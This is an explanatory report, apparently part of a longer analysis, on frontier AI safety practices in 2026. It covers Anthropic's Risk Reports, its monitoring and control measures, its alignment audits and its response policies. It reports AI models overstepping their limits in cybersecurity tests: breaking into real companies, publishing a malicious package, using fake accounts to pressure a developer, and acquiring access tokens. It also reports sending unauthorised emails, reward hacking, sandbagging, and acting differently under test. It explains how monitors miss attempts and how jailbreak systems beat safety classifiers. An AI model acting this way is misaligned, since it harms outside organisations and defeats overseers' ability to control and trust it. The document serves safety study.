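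When one AI reviews another's work, nobody has a reliable way to catch sabotage that the reviewer cannot recognise or deliberately ignores. The reviewer may be a copy of the model it is checking, or a closely related model, with the same blind spots. An older or separately trained model is less likely to share them but also less likely to understand the work. Evidence about whether a model has harmful goals of its own would help developers decide how far to trust it as a reviewer.

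A clean result from a check of training data can be hard to interpret. *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's roadmap, describes a check of a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training, looking for serious conflicts with the constitution that Claude could detect. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample also flagged nothing. The data may well be clean, and dropping a redundant check is sensible, but the results would be the same if someone had planted material too subtle for Claude to notice.

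A developer can also keep complete records that nobody understands. Anthropic warned investors that, as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes". If people cannot follow an AI's reasoning, a full record of its experiment lets them prove afterwards what happened, but not prevent it.

### Human approval of research decisions

People still approve much of the work and many of the decisions at Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in the month before its spring figures, according to Tom's Hardware, but engineers direct and review that work. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models, and decides with the chief executive whether each Risk Report is adequate.

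Staff can sometimes use a model before it is approved. Under Anthropic's now-retired alignment goal, the officer could let staff use a new model temporarily before its alignment audit was complete, and usually would. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the model may have done a month of research on its successor by the deadline.

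Anthropic's published plans do not list which research decisions a person has to approve, but they may soon. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes another passage in the November 2 filing. Anthropic told investors that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build future frontier models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

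The main difficulty with human review is time. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take the whole working day. The engineer can skim the code, let AI do most of the reviewing, or delay everyone else's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If so, human review is not slowing Anthropic much, perhaps because AI has made reviewing easier or because reviewers are looking less closely.

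A developer could require careful human approval for a few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, changing what the training rewards, or giving AI agents wider access. A small team could study each decision for days without delaying routine work. This requires no new science, but it would slow development somewhat, and a company in a close race would be tempted to shorten the list. Anthropic is separately preparing options for governments to limit the pace of development.

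A list of decisions that need human approval would miss harm that builds up through small choices. An AI system that runs thousands of experiments decides which results to repeat, which to drop and how to describe the rest. Each choice may look reasonable even if together they steer people towards a particular design. An approver who reads only the AI's summary is approving a decision that the AI has largely made. Nobody knows how to identify in advance which small choices need a person's attention, or how to tell when approval has become a formality. Developers could partly test for this by adding deliberately flawed proposals to the queue and counting how many the approvers reject.

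### Limits on the most senior insiders

Anthropic recommends that even malicious employees with the most access should get no significant help from AI in causing a catastrophe. Developers would need rules for how their staff may use AI, and would have to divide, restrict or monitor access so that nobody could get around those rules. The recommendation covers the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. It also covers internal tools with fewer restrictions than customer products, and secret changes to models.

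AI makes it easier for a company's leaders to misuse its research because they need fewer accomplices. An executive who wanted to do this once had to persuade many skilled people, any of whom could refuse or tell someone. With enough AI agents, a handful of people might be able to do the same work. Their tools may also be stronger than anything available outside the company. In August, Anthropic had an internal model called Model 2 that it did not plan to release.

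Anthropic already has some checks in place. Staff need a second person's approval to access the weights. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, so a chief executive who wanted to mislead the public about a danger would have many potential witnesses. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one executive who receives these reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

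These measures make misconduct easier to expose but do not physically prevent it. The stronger limits are only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's own, narrower plan is to have AI search the central records for concerning behaviour by insiders. The ASL-3 security standard already does not cover insiders who have access to systems that process the weights.

Banks and military commands have long used some of the methods that stronger controls would need. They require two people for a dangerous action, separate the staff who operate a system from those who audit it, and rotate people out of sensitive posts. A developer could require a board member or an outside inspector to approve any change to the monitoring system, and could store a copy of the records where no executive can delete it. A company can do all of this without government involvement. But its leaders would have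 to agree to restrict themselves, and keep agreeing, because the chief executive usually has a large say in who holds the other posts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, though the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body Anthropic created to help oversee the company.

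Hidden loyalty is the hardest case. A senior engineer might train a model to obey one person's secret instructions but otherwise behave normally, and no known test can show that a large model has no such loyalty. Anthropic's prototype for checking that answers come from the approved weights would expose someone who swapped in a different model, but not hidden behaviour already in the approved weights. A search of the training records might find the change, unless the same engineer had influence over the records or over the AI that searches them.

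### Resistance to state-backed users

A hostile government may be able to use a model through an ordinary account instead of stealing it. Anthropic recommends that developers prevent both their products and stolen weights from making any user, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It suggests security at roughly SL4 to prevent theft of the weights.

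Anthropic has made its clearest progress here in testing its own defences. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal jailbreak-finding method that would match or exceed what the participants in its bounty programme could find together. It hoped the method would eventually keep it ahead of state-backed teams. It was moderately confident of succeeding by January 1, 2027, and finished on October 6.

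The company built an automated system and compared it with bounties in which people tried to defeat the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The bounties ran from April 20 to September 11. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of classifiers, making 24 pairs. The system did better than the best human submission in 23 pairs and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

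This is a strong result even though the 24 pairs are not independent, since the same eight questions appear three times. It lets Anthropic test a new classifier within days. It is evidence about attack rather than defence, because Anthropic still has to fix the weakness that each successful jailbreak exposes. A state with good engineers could build a similar system, but it would have to work through accounts that Anthropic can close. The bounty hunters stand in for such a state, and nobody outside a few governments knows how well they represent it. Anthropic's goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but its published comparison covers only biological ones.

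State-backed users can also spread their work over many accounts so that no single request looks dangerous. Anthropic says it has already seen coordinated efforts to use its systems for espionage. By January 1, it aims to have AI that can investigate patterns across many users with little or no human help. The first version will cover only possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

Investigators also need customer data, which Anthropic promises many customers it will not keep. This promise protects legitimate secrets but leaves little to examine if a customer turns out to be hostile. The company finished an internal study of this conflict in March and decided in May not to set a public goal. Instead, it has begun what it calls a major project to improve data retention for certain future models.

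Better classifiers may not stop a state from using a commercial AI service to speed up its research. A request for help with a dangerous virus has recognisable content, but a state that wants faster progress in robotics, energy or AI itself would send the same requests as an honest company, about simulations, code and experimental results. Blocking those requests would remove much of the product's value. A developer can check who its customers are and limit how much research each can automate, but a government can set up an ordinary-looking company and buy access through it. Nobody has a dependable way to sell automation of broadly useful research while preventing a determined state from benefiting.

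## Assurance that a highly capable model is aligned

When AI systems do more work than people can check, a developer has to rely partly on the systems themselves. So the developer needs good grounds for believing that the systems are aligned, meaning that they have no goals or habits the developer would reject.

### The affirmative case

Most safety tests are designed to detect dangerous behaviour. If testers find none, the model may be safe, or they may have looked in the wrong places. A developer therefore needs more than that result to make an affirmative case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a model is acceptably low.

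Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to write an affirmative case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, a level it called the ASL-4 threshold for AI research. The case had to name the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. The rewritten policy only recommends this to the industry, so Anthropic had no binding duty to produce an affirmative case when it met the automated-research threshold in November. Its Risk Reports do contain something close to one.

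A developer can argue that a model could not do serious harm, that it would not try, or that safeguards would stop it. Inability is the easiest to test, because testers can set a task and see whether the model fails. In one test from early 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main task. With a monitor reading its reasoning, the model succeeded 18% of the time. If attempts are independent, a model with that success rate has about a 0.02% chance of succeeding five times in a row, compared with 59% for a model that succeeds 90% of the time.

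Opus 4.6 already did better on that test than its recent predecessors. Arguments that a model is unable to carry out sabotage weaken with each generation, because the skills sabotage requires, such as planning over long periods and working without help, also make a model useful for research, and developers are working hard to improve them. The affirmative case then has to rest more on the model's goals and on oversight, which are both harder to test.

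### From a pilot to regular reports

Anthropic (2025) described its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 as an example of the evidence it expected to need at the ASL-4 threshold, which that model had not crossed. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the model acting on its own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR reviewed the argument.

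The pilot relied on the model being poor at deception. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when asked to, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Some evidence came from automated monitoring of about 90% of employees' use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Incomplete monitoring can show that a model doesn't sabotage code often, but it is much weaker evidence against rare sabotage.

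When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Ruling out that a model had crossed the ASL-4 threshold was getting harder, and Anthropic's judgements had become more subjective than it wanted. Writing a report in either case meant that less depended on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

The first report under this promise, published on February 10, 2026, covered Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In rare cases the model had sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, and during internal trials it had aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give access to other systems. Anthropic attributed this limited misalignment to the model trying to complete the task by any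 available means, a tendency that caused much more trouble that summer.

Two weeks later Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still included the models' limited ability among its main claims about sabotage. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that it would have to reduce risks faster to keep them low. By August it had raised the rating to "low". The August report no longer included limited ability in general among its main claims, although Anthropic still used it as supporting evidence. The argument now depended on the narrower claim that models could not do harm secretly.

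### The eight claims of August 2026

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed its models as of July 15, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. The misalignment part concerns an AI system that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* groups Anthropic's eight routes to such harm into pairs:

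- undermining safety research, by holding back effort or by targeted sabotage;
- helping future misaligned models, through flaws in code or training data;
- escaping control, by copying itself elsewhere or running unnoticed inside the company;
- interfering with research at other AI developers, or with decisions in major governments.

Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it already has reason to think exists from unknown misalignment. The unknown kind is either pervasive, meaning it would appear in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

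Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this formula is true by definition and doesn't tell anyone how to measure its terms. He is right, but the formula shows which term each claim is supposed to keep small.

| Claim | Strength Anthropic gives it | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Could not do it secretly |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Would not try |
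| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely | Would not try |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low, with less confidence than Claim 3 | Would not try, and lacks the skill |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Would be stopped |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Would be stopped |
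| 7. The eight routes cover the dangers that matter | Sufficient | Scope |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Low | Scope |

Anthropic defines covert capabilities (Claim 1) as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to assess and restrain its models. Its evidence comes from tests in which the models did badly at complex reasoning without writing it down, keeping plans out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now. But a model good at hiding things might do badly on these tests on purpose.

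The tests depend heavily on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training rewards reasoning for looking good, a model may learn to write good-looking reasoning regardless of what it is going to do. Anthropic tries to avoid rewarding reasoning this way, but it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident. It traced the problem to configuration errors and added technical protections.

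Claim 2 is that known misalignment would do little catastrophic harm. The argument for it is that when the models misbehaved, they did so to complete tasks that people had given them. Anthropic admitted that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect. When it published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported on August 4.

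Anthropic combines four weaker arguments that its new models have no unknown pervasive misalignment (Claim 3). Earlier Claude models had similar training and showed no such misalignment, so Anthropic considers it "unlikely" in the new models. Experiments in which Anthropic trained models to be misaligned support a rating of "somewhat unlikely", because the results were easy to notice. A review of the actual training also supports "somewhat unlikely", and the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the finished model, supports "unlikely". From all four arguments, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

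Several modest pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they would fail for different reasons, but some of the evidence here would fail for the same reason. The good record of earlier models and the results of the alignment assessment are both reassuring only if developers would have noticed a misaligned model. The experiments are also weak evidence, because misalignment that researchers create on purpose may be much cruder than misalignment that arises by accident.

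Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its assessment, but Mowshowitz thinks it undermines it far more if the model is dangerous. A harmless model behaves much the same when it recognises a test, while a model with harmful goals has a reason to behave well until the test is over. An average over harmless models therefore understates the problem for the dangerous model the test is meant to find. Claude, which Anthropic also had review the report, raised a related concern that training may have fitted the models to the assessment.

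Context-dependent misalignment (Claim 4) is harder to rule out because it is rarer. Anthropic relies on similar evidence here but is less confident, and adds that current models would have to get too many things right for a rare flaw to cause a catastrophe.

The main argument for safeguards (Claim 5) is that a model causing this kind of harm would probably try more than once, many attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, monitors would catch at least one, and people would then act. Monitors that caught only 10% of attempts would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. Because they would probably miss a single attempt, Anthropic argues separately about irreversible acts, such as a model copying itself out of the company.

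Detection is useful only if a person sees the warning. A second stage of Anthropic's monitoring reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, and staff then read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. In two of Anthropic's tests, the second stage also discarded most of the real problems. The argument still holds because repeated attempts give monitors many chances to catch them, but these misses matter a lot if the second stage consistently discards the same kind of problem.

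Anthropic is least confident about stopping misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown (Claim 6). Such misalignment would already have escaped its tests, so its understanding of the model would have to be badly wrong. It bases its claim that the list of eight routes is complete (Claim 7) mostly on a careful search for others. It considers deliberate tampering a low risk (Claim 8) because hiding a capable backdoor would be difficult and few people would have a motive. However, someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more harm than they intended.

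### How much depends on the weakest claim

Anthropic thought these arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". It chose "low" instead because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain, as Axios also reported. Mowshowitz is inclined to say "medium", and points out that none of these ratings has a strict definition.

Anthropic's most weakly worded claim is that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to stop unknown pervasive misalignment. On its own, this weakens the conclusion only slightly. If there is a 1% chance that such misalignment exists and a 40% chance that safeguards fail to stop it, the chance of both is 0.4%.

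That multiplication is valid only if the 40% already allows for how badly wrong Anthropic must be if the misalignment exists. A model that had hidden its goals from every test would probably also be good at hiding from monitors. Both numbers depend on the claim that models lack strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without it.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that the models lack these capabilities, and that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% if they lack them and 5% if they have them. The overall risk is then 0.59%, nearly six times the risk in the favourable case, and about 85% of it comes from the 10% chance that Anthropic is wrong about secrecy. Better tests of whether the models can deceive their overseers could therefore change the total much more than further evidence about their usual behaviour would.

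Anthropic lists this among the report's main limitations. The others are that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, that models may notice tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Three of the four concern how far Anthropic can trust what it observes. "Low" therefore reasonably describes the July models if their abilities were roughly what they appeared to be. It is much less reassuring as a forecast, because developers expect their models to improve in the abilities that the argument assumes are weak.

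### Unauthorised access in the summer of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

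All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company. Each model had to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional company's network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. As is usual in tests of hacking ability, the models ran without the safeguards that block such behaviour in the public versions.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
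- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target in four separate runs. It recognised each time that the company was real, and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

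In the separate AISI incident, AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

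In July, Anthropic blamed the cybersecurity incidents more on the test setup than on the models. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that judgement. The company regretted making such strong statements about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It now also blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

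Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. When the evidence of a real network was clearer, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Fresh copies of the model, shown single pieces of evidence without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

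In most of the reruns, the research model continued its attack, although it had stopped on its own in the original incident. Its original good behaviour may have been luck. This undercuts Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July, based on that behaviour, that newer models might respond better.

These findings are not evidence of hidden goals. Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercises, did not coordinate with other AI systems and did not conceal what they had done. After finding the fourth incident, it ran automated scans of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. This is good evidence that such incidents are rare in Anthropic's records, although it depends on Claude recognising bad behaviour by Claude.

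The incidents weaken the argument about detection more. The earliest happened in January, and Anthropic noticed none of them until OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. Mowshowitz asks whether the company would notice if its models misbehaved internally. Anthropic can answer that it monitored internal programming work more closely than tests run by partners, and that its newer monitors reliably block this behaviour in real time. But another set of new monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's description of its environment.

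### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside partners and briefly paused its own. It moved high-risk tests into stronger isolation and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check the isolation before each test, monitor it in real time and state the permitted targets. They must also phrase limits as instructions, because "You should not access the internet" remains a clear rule even if someone has left the connection open.

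Dealing with the model's behaviour is harder. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Some tasks are faulty and let the model earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic suspected that reward hacking had contributed to the incidents, so it tested this by training a model on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly in the same simulations.

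The experiment shows that reward hacking can cause such behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents. Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. In April, about three months before it discovered the incidents, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for cheating, broken tasks or other faults. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings. By then Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could check them.

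Newer models appear to behave better. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on a real network, or they might have behaved well in other tests because they recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this in the AISI case too. According to XenoSpectrum, the competing explanations there are better training and awareness of the test.

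### What alignment audits can find

An alignment audit checks whether a model has goals or habits that its developer doesn't want. Auditors interview the model, put it in difficult situations, search its training data and use interpretability tools to look for concepts represented inside it. In a blind test of how well this works, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

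Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would reward, including odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes. Three of four teams found the hidden objective within three days. The fourth team failed. Like an outside evaluator with an ordinary account, it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

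AI can run many more audits than people can, but each audit is less likely to succeed. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave an AI system the same puzzle, and it identified the underlying cause in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another system combined the findings of many separate investigations. A different AI auditor found seven of ten unwanted behaviours that the researchers had planted through written instructions.

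These results are useful, and the researchers made the test harder by training the model not to reveal its objective when questioned. But the test was easier than a real audit in one way, because the human teams knew there was probably something to find. In a real audit, nobody knows the right answer, and finding nothing might mean the model is fine. Tools and models have also both become stronger since 2025, so the old success rates are weak evidence of how well audits work today.

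Mythos 5 accidentally provided a harder test. Anthropic's audit before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models, and it tested for roughly the right kind of behaviour. But it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, which was the situation that brought out the worst behaviour.

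Interpretability helped only a little after the incident. Anthropic found that interpretability evidence "weakly" suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. If researchers could measure such mismatches reliably, they would depend much less on a model's own account of its reasons. For now, the evidence can justify suspicion about a particular transcript, but it is not good enough to certify that a model is aligned. Audits can still lead a developer to hold a model back, as OpenAI did with one that fell short in its alignment tests in September.

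### Whether high confidence is possible in time

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very capable AI arrived within a few years. Such a case would have to withstand close outside scrutiny and show that the risk of disaster was very low. Greenblatt doubted that the science would be ready or that companies would slow down to wait for it.

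Events since then mostly support the first doubt. Anthropic now describes building tests that represent how a model will behave in use as an open research problem. Running more tests of the existing kind would not solve it. A developer can easily run about 30,000 tests, and if the model passes them all, the result shows with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. That conclusion is valid only if the tests resemble the situations the model will meet and the model does not behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

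Research is also slow compared with development. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23 and published its full assessment nearly seven weeks later. By then it was comparing Mythos 5 with two newer models. A company can therefore learn a lot about one generation of models while having little direct evidence about the next.

One reply is that a developer can do without proof of alignment if it assumes that the model might be hostile and relies on monitoring, isolation and limited access. This approach, known as AI control, depends much less on alignment research. The four summer incidents show how much ordinary containment can help, since Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if internet access had been properly blocked. But control works only if the model cannot defeat the controls, so the developer must strengthen them at least as quickly as models improve.

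Anthropic has also been more optimistic about the problems it can identify. In April, it saw "an achievable path to significant improvement" on the failures it had found in Mythos Preview. Its later data give this some support, since biased reasoning has generally declined across its public models and more alignment training appears to reduce it further. Reducing known failures makes a model safer but does not show that no others remain, so it supports moderate confidence better than high confidence.

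A developer could also try to establish that an AI about as capable as the best human experts can be trusted, then use it to work on aligning more powerful systems. The developer's staff could still follow much of that AI's work. They would have to stop building stronger models for long enough to use its help, and they would need to trust conclusions that they could not check. The plan reduces how much of the alignment problem people must solve themselves, but it makes their initial decision to trust the AI extremely important.

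More time would help with all of these approaches. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable slowdown partly because safety research needs time to catch up. On the evidence of 2026, a developer can reasonably argue that present models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but cannot yet make an argument that would remain convincing for a model able to deceive its overseers.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

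An outsider reading a public Risk Report can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is complete or accurate. METR's review of the August misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), went a step further by using the internal version of the report, but it relied on that version alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

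Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic gave them company computers and a place to work, and waived any veto over publication of their risk analysis. Reviewers with this access can look for evidence the company overlooked or chose not to include.

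The company can still withhold secrets, but METR could say in its November review of research acceleration whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material. Readers can then tell where the public evidence is incomplete, even if they don't know what is missing.

METR is also investigating the four hacking incidents under a separate agreement. That agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs, but the contract does not guarantee this.

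Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI has spread the work more widely. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that set the scope of each organisation's work. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

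These arrangements depend on the companies' continued consent. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer, which would give evaluators some protection from management. According to Mowshowitz, the trust did not use that power for the August report.

Greater access also does not give evaluators better scientific methods. They read the same chains of thought as the company's staff, and a model that recognises Anthropic's tests may also recognise METR's. However, an embedded team of evaluators could test the company's auditors by having someone plant a flaw in a copy of a new model, without telling the alignment staff what it was, and publishing how often the normal pre-release audit found it.

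## What the frameworks say happens when a safeguard is missing

No developer has publicly shown that it has SL4 security, or an alignment argument that would hold for a model able to deceive its overseers. The leading developers have all written about what they would do if a required safeguard were missing. A developer can stop work on a model or withdraw it, delay the next step until the safeguard is ready, substitute another measure, disclose the gap and carry on, or revise the rule. Anthropic's policy has included each of these five options at some point.

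### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and release if its safeguards fell behind its models, with one exception. According to Williams and Freund, the exception was an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent the catastrophe. In the second version of the policy, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

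Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has the most detailed instructions for a missing safeguard. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. The company might block some answers or switch to a weaker model for dangerous subjects to prevent misuse, and might move the weights to a dedicated, isolated network to prevent theft. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would pick the one that changed least for customers.

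If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It expected to need these steps rarely. It promised not to train another model of equal or greater ability until ASL-3 security was in place. It could still train models without the required protections against misuse, which is reasonable because that danger comes mainly from customers.

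Anthropic wrote these steps only for ASL-3. For higher thresholds, it promised to describe the safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached them. It also said it would deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of the next set of thresholds. Taken literally, this meant Anthropic could not store a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress until it had written and met the ASL-4 security standard.

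Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival without equivalent safeguards posed a serious risk to the world, because its own models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It did not promise to remain safer than the rival. The promise to pause was therefore conditional, although Anthropic described the policy in its opening summary as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

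### The structure of version 3

Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. Its main reason was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started with strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if its competitors had none. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic commits to stronger ones only if its competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead.

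Anthropic still listed *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as its newest version on December 2. Under this policy, what happens when a safeguard is missing depends on whether the safeguard is part of the company's own plans or the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic says that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations.

Anthropic's own plans become less firm as the danger grows. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. On known chemical and biological weapons and on misaligned AI, it expects to keep meeting the recommendations it makes for the whole industry, but gives no guarantee. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, and says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

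Many of the details are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments", but it must report any that it misses. It keeps completed and changed goals, with their earlier wording, in a public archive called *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, so readers can see when a target changes. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause if it fails to carry out its plans, and Williams and Freund think it unclear whether the company would.

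If Anthropic falls short of an industry-wide recommendation, it mainly has to disclose the gap. In each Risk Report, it must discuss whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds and, where this matters, whether it meets the corresponding standard. These reports are due every three to six months, and the last one came out in August, so by February 2027 Anthropic should have to discuss whether its security and its evidence of alignment match what it recommends for automated research.

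Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It may argue that industry-wide AI risk is high but that its own models add little to it. It must then compare its safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it. The requirement for board and Trust approval is a stronger check than the old footnote, but it applies only if Anthropic acknowledges how much it relies on the argument.

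### When Anthropic would still delay

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will then delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
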